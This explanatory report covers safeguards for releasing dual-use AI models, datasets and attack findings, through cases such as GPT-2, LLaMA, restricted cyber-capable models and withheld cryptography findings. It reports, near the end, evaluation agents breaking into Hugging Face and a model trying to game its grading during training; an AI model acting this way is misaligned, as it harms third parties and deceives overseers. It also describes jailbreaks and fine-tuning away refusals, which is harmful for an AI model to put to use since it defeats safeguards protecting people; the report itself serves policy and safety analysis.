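# Safeguards for Releasing AI Models, Datasets and Attack Findings That Could Be Misused

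## What is released and how its misuse can be limited

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) regularly release things that others can use to cause harm. For example, a company releases a language model, a university group posts a dataset of photographs copied from the web, and a security researcher describes a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer questions its developer meant it to refuse. These are all *artifacts*, a term that covers anything a developer or researcher can release, including models, access to models, data, code, prompts and written findings. Release safeguards are the steps that people releasing an artifact take to limit who gets it, in what form, when and on what terms.

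Nearly all such artifacts are *dual use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. A model that finds security holes for a program's owner will find the same holes for an attacker. Sorting artifacts into harmless and harmful is therefore of little use, and the debate is instead about *uplift*, which is how much an artifact adds to what an attacker could already do without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) measures uplift against a baseline of the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. A model that repeats a public encyclopedia entry on a poison gives almost no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, applies the same idea to society as a whole under the name "marginal risk", and warns that each release can add an acceptably small amount of risk while the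 total grows large.

### What a misuser could do with each artifact

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are determined by training. The developer of a *hosted model* keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send requests through a web page, an app or a programming interface (API). The developer of an *open-weight model* puts the weights online, where anyone can download, run and alter them.

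People who misuse a hosted model mostly do so by sending it requests. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which attackers consulted popular chat interfaces before terrorist attacks, and others in which users got early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write malicious code. Developers train their models to refuse such requests. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests, so someone who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by late 2025. Universal jailbreaks were getting harder to find in some areas. For biological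 misuse, finding one took about 40 times as much expert effort for one model as for another released six months apart from it.

Open weights also let a misuser modify the model itself. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, can remove refusals altogether with only a small number of harmful examples. This admission carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models. Not every misuser needs the skill to fine-tune a model, because one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everybody else. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) put the number of text models fine-tuned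 to disable safeguards in the thousands.

Image generators differ in that their output can itself be the harm, with no further step at which the misuser could fail. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Solaiman and colleagues describe minors using apps built on image models to make sexual images of other minors.

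A scraped dataset, one that software has collected from public web pages, lets someone train a new system without the original developer's restrictions. It may also expose the people whose information it contains, who seldom agreed to be included. Attack prompts are the easiest to misuse, since they only need to be copied and pasted. Findings about flaws vary widely in how much they help an attacker. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms that affected no system in use, so it gave criminals little immediate help, whereas details of a working flaw in a bank's software could help them at once.

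### The safeguards

The most restrictive option is to withhold the whole artifact. This keeps full control over it but gives up all the benefits of release, including outside scrutiny. When Google withheld its image generator Imagen, outsiders could judge it only by the samples the company chose to show.

More often, people withhold only part of a project. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, divides a research project into insights, data, model, code and interface, each of which the team can release or hold back separately. A team might publish just enough data for others to check its results, or training code that runs on a single processor but not on hundreds. Developers can also restrict some of a model's abilities. OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model in September 2026 but meant to limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities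 to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The risk is that a team misjudges which part matters. In one of Partnership on AI's scenarios, a student rebuilds the dangerous system from the pieces that its makers thought safe.

One way to limit misuse is to delay publication. In *coordinated disclosure*, a practice borrowed from computer security, the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or an agreed date. The period in between, when the flaw is kept private, is the *embargo*. This works when someone can fix the flaw. Partnership on AI gives the counterexample of a method for making realistic fake video, where the weakness is in human eyesight and there is no vendor to notify.

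*Gated access* controls who gets the artifact by requiring people to apply, identify themselves or wait for approval. Vetting takes labour and invites complaints of gatekeeping. An approved user can also share a password or pass on a file, though Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, still counts gating as a real barrier.

A *use licence* forbids specific uses of a model or dataset but does not make users unable to carry them out. The developers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion both chose such licences. To enforce one, the licensor has to discover the breach and then pay for lawyers. People who upload altered copies of a model also do not always keep the restrictions.

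*Safety filters* are separate programs, often classifier models, that block harmful requests or outputs. The design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) has one classifier for user inputs and another for model outputs. Requests can also be redirected rather than blocked. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that Anthropic built a system for its Fable 5 model that hands certain risky requests to a less capable model. Filters also stop some harmless requests, called *false positives*, and someone has to choose what counts as harmful. Stable Diffusion's original filter caught sexual images but mostly let gore through, a choice Solaiman calls a normative judgement.

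Monitoring and account bans work after misuse has begun. A developer who logs requests can spot a pattern of abuse, cap the number of requests and close the account. These measures, like filters, work only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without filters or logging.

### From closed to open

Solaiman proposed a gradient of six levels of model release, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022, as an alternative to the two categories, open and closed, that public debate tends to use.

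| Level | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or selected samples | Imagen | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months | The timing of the next step |
| Hosted | A web page or app | Midjourney | Filters, logs, accounts, withdrawal |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 | The same, with more room for outside research |
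| Downloadable | Weights, but not every component | OPT-175B | Licence terms and the missing components |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | GPT-J | Licence terms at most |

Staged release differs from the other options in this list because it moves a model along the gradient over time. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in 2026, starting with vetted security partners, then moving to wider access and an API, and publishing the weights last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves staged release out of its version of the gradient and adds two distinctions. It separates APIs that only answer requests from those that let customers fine-tune the model, which is sensible because fine-tuning can override safeguards even on a hosted model. It also separates fully open release from the same release under a use licence.

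*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary where the weights become public. The table supports this, since the developer can still intervene in the rows above that boundary but has little more than a licence in the rows below it.

How easily people can use a model depends on more than whether its weights are released. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at reduced precision took at least eight specialist processors, which Solaiman and colleagues estimated cost about $200,000 in early 2025, while someone with no technical skill can use a closed model through a well-designed app. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, some were about 400 times the size of others. A rule for all open-weight models would therefore cover both models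 that fit on a laptop and ones that need a server room. The cost of hardware is a weaker barrier than it looks, though, because people can rent processors by the hour.

Restricting access to models also has drawbacks. Some research on how models work requires the weights. Hospitals and firms with sensitive records may want a model that runs on their own premises, and speakers of small languages may need one they can adapt, because no large company will do it for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that opening the weights of some models could enable acute misuse, while keeping the weights of others closed could hold back science or concentrate power.

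### What a developer can take back

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later, it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues compare the two cases because OpenAI could not have retrieved the downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, whatever problems anyone found in them.

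Deleting a model from hosting sites stops many casual misusers, but a determined one needs only a single surviving copy. Copies of datasets also survive withdrawal. The *Code of Ethics* of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors not to use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, which would be unnecessary if withdrawal removed the copies. Accidental releases cannot be undone either. Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

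This asymmetry is the best argument for starting closed. A developer can open a hosted model next year, but cannot undo an open release made today. However, the argument gives no basis for deciding how long to wait, and taken alone it would justify waiting forever, even as the drawbacks of closure grow. Hosting is also not fully reversible, because switching off a model does not erase the malicious code or fake photographs it has already produced.

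### A team finds a universal jailbreak

Outside researchers who discover a universal jailbreak for a popular hosted model could publish the fact that it exists, the class of method, the reusable template, the full prompts, or the model's outputs. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) faced this choice on a larger scale in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tested known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models for MLCommons, a consortium that runs benchmark tests, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

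Publishing only the fact that a model can be jailbroken helps customers, who learn not to rely on its refusals. Attackers gain almost nothing from it, because testers keep finding such jailbreaks whenever they look for them. But readers can't test the claim, so they have to trust the team that published it.

Naming the class of method, such as role-play, lets other developers check their own models for the same weakness, but it also shows attackers which methods to try. Maple and colleagues judged this level of disclosure acceptable and reported which broad categories worked best. *ADVERSA* (2026) also names the general framings that succeeded but withholds the exact wording. Its author notified no vendor, on the ground that the framings were already widely known. It is less certain how long this level of disclosure will stay safe. *Paper2Skill* (2026) presents a system for turning published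 jailbreak papers into reusable tests and warns that it could make attacks easier to reproduce in bulk. As such tools improve, a careful description of a method becomes easier to turn into a working attack.

The template is the text into which a user can insert any harmful request, and it provides most of the uplift from a universal jailbreak. Unskilled users gain the most. Researchers also benefit because they could use the template to repeat the test on other models. Otherwise, they must reinvent the method or accept the result without checking it.

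Full prompts, with the harmful requests filled in, add little for an attacker who already has the template, but researchers need them to rerun the exact experiment. Maple and colleagues withheld the template, the full prompts and their code, both to limit misuse and because developers could train their models on published test prompts and score well without making the models any safer.

Outputs are the easiest part of a release to misjudge. If the model gave accurate instructions for something dangerous, publishing them lets readers use them, even if the model is later fixed. If the team withholds them, readers cannot tell whether the jailbreak produced dangerous content or content that only sounded dangerous. This is a real concern because Maple and colleagues found that the AI judges they used tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.

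As a compromise, the team can show the sensitive material only to approved reviewers. Maple and colleagues keep the complete record for authorised auditors, and one member organisation had reviewed the attack code by the time of publication. This is better than no check, but much weaker than letting any sceptic try to reproduce the results. The team can also delay release until the vulnerability is fixed. The developer of a hosted model can fix it for every user at once, which makes the template much less useful to attackers, at least against that model. Old copies of an open-weight model stay vulnerable, but anyone able to fine-tune them could have removed the refusals anyway, so the jailbreak mainly helps people who can't fine-tune.

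Each step of this reasoning depends on a guess about behaviour: that attackers would not have found the template themselves, that the developer will use the embargo to fix something, and that approved reviewers will do their reviews. Testing these guesses requires evidence about which safeguards reduce misuse, by how much, and how much they hinder honest users and science.

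## Case histories: AI models released in stages, behind access checks or not at all

The earliest evidence on these guesses comes from individual releases. A case can show that access restrictions failed, or how long a developer's lead over its rivals lasted, but not what would have happened if the developer had released everything on the first day.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, and people still bring up the case whenever a developer withholds a model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's own account. GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs, and the company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It therefore released the weights (also called parameters) of four versions, smallest first: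 124 million in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions wrote better, so OpenAI hoped to use what it learned from each size when deciding on the next. In May it also published sample outputs from all four sizes, which let outsiders train detectors for versions they couldn't yet download.

Four outside groups agreed to study GPT-2 during the delay, with early access to the larger versions under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface. At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article from its opening paragraphs, picked the three or four most readable results out of every 20, and asked people whether they were credible. People rated the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest versions the figure was around 75%, statistically similar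 to the real articles. Because hand-picking makes a model's output look better than it typically is, Kreps and McCain repeated the study with an automated pipeline. In that study, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. The version that brought the larger improvement was already on the internet by November, so holding back the last one would have protected little.

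The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and produced text that kept to each collection's ideology. Most of it got past GROVER, an existing detector. OpenAI's own detector did better, with about 95% accuracy on the largest model, but its test set was half human and half machine text. If one post in a hundred on a real platform came from GPT-2, a detector that misclassified 5% of human posts and 5% of machine-written ones would flag about five human posts for every machine-written post it caught.

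Meanwhile, a student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing the model after talking to researchers. Two people at Brown University published their version, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI had trouble finding out how far such efforts had got because labs keep unpublished work private. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable once the smaller model and its description were public.

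OpenAI also found no large-scale misuse of GPT-2. It monitored forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns and saw some people discuss misusing the model, mostly after the press coverage and with little technical understanding. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that the staged release worked. Forums mainly show what amateurs are doing, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see the activity of states or sophisticated criminals. The model may also have been too poor a tool to be worth misusing, since it still needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages.

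The nine months allowed time for the partner studies, a public detector and a template agreement for sharing models. But the partners could have done their work through private access, without any public release of the smaller models. OpenAI also chose the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing it over unflattering findings. In the cases since then, the developer has made this choice alone, except once, when a government was involved.

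### GPT-3 behind an interface, LLaMA behind a form

OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. From June 2020, people approved by the company could use the model through a web page or an API. OpenAI again feared mass-produced disinformation, but it also wanted to sell the service.

Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement in *Structured Access* and proposed a theory of it. A file of weights is both information, which people can copy and alter, and a tool. A developer who tries to control misuse by sharing only some of the information has no right amount to share, because users will have either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. People could find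 substitute code online. Hosting a model avoids this problem because people can use the tool without receiving the information.

Shevlane argues that structured access requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. GPT-2's release does not meet this standard, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at propaganda, and anyone could retrain them.

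OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it generally considered safe (extracting keywords), those it banned (spam) and those it judged case by case (writing social media posts). A developer with this control can tighten its rules, but it can also relax them when it has a product to sell. In 2021 OpenAI wanted to keep developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3. It dropped the waiting list that November and launched ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot, a year later.

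On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. It approved applicants case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. By March 3, a week later, somebody had posted a link to download the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta had reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, so abilities that OpenAI had offered only through an interface for nearly three years were now available to anyone with suitable hardware.

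Meta checked who received LLaMA's weights, but a single careless or defiant recipient could pass them on, so each approval raised the risk of a leak. GPT-3's weights stayed on OpenAI's servers and are not known to have leaked. LLaMA's leak therefore doesn't show that access checks in general don't work. Meta offered the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted a licence.

### Models that find software flaws

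In 2026 the main worry was software security. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, but did not release it to the public. The company considered it too dangerous to release, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). An attacker with such a model could find flaws in widely used software faster than anyone could fix them.

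Access went instead to organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's programme page, *Project Glasswing*, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 further organisations. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own defences. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

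InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion in which commenters recalled GPT-2 and asked whether the Mythos Preview announcement was marketing again. A company does gain something from saying that its product is too powerful to sell. But Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, while GPT-2 had no such results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, posted on the day of the announcement, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare.

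A week later, OpenAI took a different approach and announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that its programme for security workers, begun in February, would grow to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals could qualify for the first tier by passing an automated identity check. The highest tiers required more proof that the user did defensive security work, and gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the model trained to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI warned that it might limit access when it could not see how customers used the model.

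OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place by May. With the ordinary GPT-5.5, a user who asks for a demonstration attack on a published flaw gets a refusal or a harmless substitute. A verified defender gets the demonstration, for use on systems they are authorised to test. GPT-5.5-Cyber, in preview for a small group, will also run such an attack against a live target, for firms that clients hire to break into their systems. From June 1, individuals using the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing, because a stolen login would give a thief the vetted person's privileges.

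OpenAI intended the Cyber version of GPT-5.5 to be at most slightly more skilled than the standard one. It vetted people for permission to use abilities that the standard model also had. This approach lets a company admit far more defenders than Anthropic did, but the company must rely more on the public version's refusals and filters, because someone who jailbreaks that version gets much of what vetted users have.

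OpenAI initially released its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, to far fewer users. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated June 26, said the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had approved each partner individually, whereas OpenAI said it had "shared" their participation with the government. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI objected to making this process routine, arguing that it kept the best tools from defenders as well as from everyone else.

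The restriction lasted 13 days, about as long as the two further weeks of human red-teaming OpenAI had planned. It ended on July 9, when OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 models to users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here, with a trio of options* (2026). The delay probably left time for little else, since software makers need more than two weeks to find and repair flaws across their products.

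Google's first restricted model of this kind was Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it reserved in July for governments and trusted partners. Gemini 4 Argon followed on September 30, presented as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Its first users came through Google's Fairwind Program, which admits selected cloud customers, government agencies and security firms (Google, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that these users got Argon without its cyber guardrails.

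Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* allows partners to carry out dual-use tasks, such as simulating an attack or taking malware apart, only for defence or academic research. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must use phishing-resistant logins and must track which employees use the model. Wider access was to begin with paying API customers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, but Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, found no confirmed date for a general launch.

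Anthropic was moving towards OpenAI's approach to access. On June 2 it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It nonetheless released Fable 5, a model of that level with filters, later that month, and had to take it offline before the end of June because of a US export control order. In September, after customers complained about refusals, it released new versions of Fable and Mythos with looser filters. Axios reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer on cybersecurity.

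On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes as the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer filters. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had withheld a model altogether. Whether the new approach protects the public better than an ungated release depends largely on how well Fable's safeguards hold up.

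### Thresholds, vetting and codes

Large developers have tried to decide in advance when to release a model by writing safety frameworks. The company picks a kind of severe harm, such as cyberattacks, and sets a *capability threshold*, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely. The company then tests each new model. Under the framework, it cannot release a model that reaches the threshold until the safeguards attached to that threshold are in place. The advantage is that the company writes the rule before it has a finished product to sell.

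The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such thresholds. A model that reaches "high" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 "high" for cybersecurity. It placed Sol below "critical" because, in tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. The Astra model, announced at the start of September, reached "critical".

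The rule looks less decisive in light of how OpenAI handled Sol and Astra. Sol was below the threshold but started with about 20 partners, while OpenAI planned to release Astra, which was above it, broadly but without some abilities. A government request explains Sol's narrow start better than the threshold does. OpenAI concedes that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gives this as a reason for adding safeguards and a phased release even below "critical". OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to sell the model and both writes the threshold and decides whether the model has reached it.

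Governments have started to take part in these decisions. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before wider release. The framework did not exist yet when Sol was ready later that month, so OpenAI and the administration improvised. Roytburg and Nolan point out that this was a reversal, because on its first day in office the same administration had scrapped a requirement for companies to submit safety tests, calling it overly burdensome.

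The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, relies more on documentation than on customer lists. The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. They are to write a safety framework that defines risk levels in advance, evaluate each model against it, protect unreleased weights from theft, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market. The code mentions staged access, such as opening an API to vetted users first, as one possible safeguard. It does not require the AI Office to approve a release. A developer that follows the code leaves a record that officials can check later. Under the arrangement for Sol, officials had a say before release,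 but the public had little to check.

### Findings that the companies kept back

The cases so far concern access to models. In late 2026, two developers had to decide what to do with some alarming discoveries made by AI models.

Anthropic published its July attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, which affected no system in use. On November 30 it published further results on lattices, the mathematics behind much of *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about other findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

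This resembles coordinated disclosure, but no vendor can issue a patch, because the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics. The remedy is for everyone to move to the post-quantum standards, which do not have these weaknesses. The National Security Agency (NSA) had called on December 2 for immediately speeding up the move for national security systems. The two companies brought their migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The embargo has no natural end, since some organisations will still be running the old cryptography years from now.

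The statement shows how much a team can disclose while keeping an attack secret. It tells organisations to migrate and which standards remain sound. It also tells a capable adversary that there is something to find and roughly where to look. Outside cryptographers cannot check the companies' assurance that the public faces no immediate threat, although US authorities reached a similar assessment.

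The New York Times had reported days earlier that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The joint statement announced no pause, and for support it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, separates caution in disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She favours the first when a finding threatens systems in use and people need time to respond. She opposes the second because cryptography has become strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few labs. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's health, though her argument does not depend on it.)

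If she is right that other labs will find the same weaknesses anyway, a pause achieves little, but an embargo also loses its value quickly. Two companies made such findings separately within a few months, which suggests that the time available is short. That favours immediately announcing the need to migrate, as the companies and the government did, over waiting until the details are safe to publish.

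### Objections to restricted release

Critics of gated access say it favours those who are already powerful. The Glasswing launch partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, which had months of access to a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and its second intake included nonprofits. But only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June, while Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools.

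OpenAI uses identity checks and published criteria instead of hand-picking partners. The company wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This is the better principle for anyone worried about favouritism, provided that the checks can distinguish defenders from attackers. In July, by contrast, Google had published no selection criteria for its restricted model, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

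Shevlane questions whether open release would spread power. People who have a copy of a model are free to use it, but they have no say over how others use it. A tool that everyone can have also does not always help the weak most. If handcuffs were freely available, the police would still make the arrests, and an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss. This argument is persuasive for surveillance but much less so for finding software flaws, because a small hospital supplier needs no legal authority to scan its own code and would benefit immediately.

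Shevlane proposes that governments or independent bodies set rules for the developer's decisions. The handling of Sol shows that government involvement is not enough without such rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the US approach "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who later joined OpenAI, complained that it had no consistent rules. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company's customers over another's and nobody could prove it.

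Another objection is that access checks can fail. LLaMA's weights leaked within a week, and OpenAI had noted in 2019 that every additional partner raises the risk of a hack or an early release. The damage is more limited with a hosted model, because a thief who takes over a vetted account can use the model until somebody notices, and keep its outputs, but does not get the weights. A developer can therefore reasonably admit thousands of people to a hosted model, even though Meta could not safely send files to a much smaller group. Theft of the weights from the developer's own servers would be as irreversible as the LLaMA leak, and vetting customers does not prevent it.

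Even access restrictions that work help only for a limited time, because rivals catch up. Students replicated GPT-2 within months. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Later that month, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with it on one test of exploiting flaws, using about a third as much output.

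Defenders of gating can accept all this and reply that the only aim was a head start. Its value depends on how people use it, and the published figures on that are incomplete. Glasswing's tally of 10,000 counts the flaws that partners found. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them, and finding a flaw early doesn't help the software's owner if it is still unpatched when a rival model arrives. The number of flaws repaired before comparable models became public would be a much better measure of whether the restriction worked.

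A model withheld from customers can still cause harm from inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The evaluator METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. No customer was involved. Google tests for related dangers before release. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. After the cryptography findings, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening the safeguards on both their internal and commercial models. A company's own staff and automated agents use its strongest models first, often months before any outsider applies for access, so containment and monitoring have to be in place before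 internal use begins.

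## Theory: when publishing helps attackers more than defenders

OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Supporters of immediate publication borrowed from the same field. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news so that others could study it, published its code, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own version and that defenders needed to understand the attack. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) concluded that reasoning that works for software flaws often doesn't work for AI research.

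In international relations, the *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to a piece of knowledge and ask whether publishing it would help attackers more than defenders.

### What each side gains

Publication helps attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers. It also helps little if they can't understand the knowledge or lack something else the attack requires. The attackers who gain most are therefore those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A bare scientific insight helps near-experts, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

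The same two tests apply to defenders, but defenders also need a fix that exists and can be distributed widely. Software vendors can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system by hand in every affected building.

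"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge: Does Publishing AI Research Reduce Misuse?" predicts that the weaknesses exploited by AI misuse will more often resemble flaws in physical locks, which are hard to fix, than flaws in software, which can be patched. This is because AI can imitate people and so exploit social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. A detector might help, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls, pay for it and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector they have access to. The defenders are often large technology companies that could probably have made the discovery themselves, so they gain less from its publication.

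Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument is convincing for fake voices and text. It applies less well to models that find software flaws, because maintainers can patch each flaw, though perhaps not as fast as the models find them.

### The balance as an expression

A simple way to write the comparison is that release does more good than harm when

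G + B > U × H

- **U** is the uplift to attackers, counted here as the number of additional successful attacks that the release makes possible.
- **H** is the expected damage from each of those attacks. It depends on the society as well as the artifact, since Tse and colleagues point out that the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how well a society can withstand misuse.
- **G** is the damage that defenders prevent because of the release and would not have prevented otherwise.
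- **B** is the benefit to honest users, including scientific progress. Shevlane and Dafoe leave this out, so their framework alone cannot settle whether to publish.

Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a tool leads to 40 extra frauds a year at $25,000 each, a cost of $1 million, and helps banks prevent $750,000 of other fraud. Publication is then worthwhile only if honest users gain more than $250,000. If banks find a fix that stops three quarters of the extra frauds, the cost falls to $250,000 and publication is worthwhile even if honest users gain nothing.

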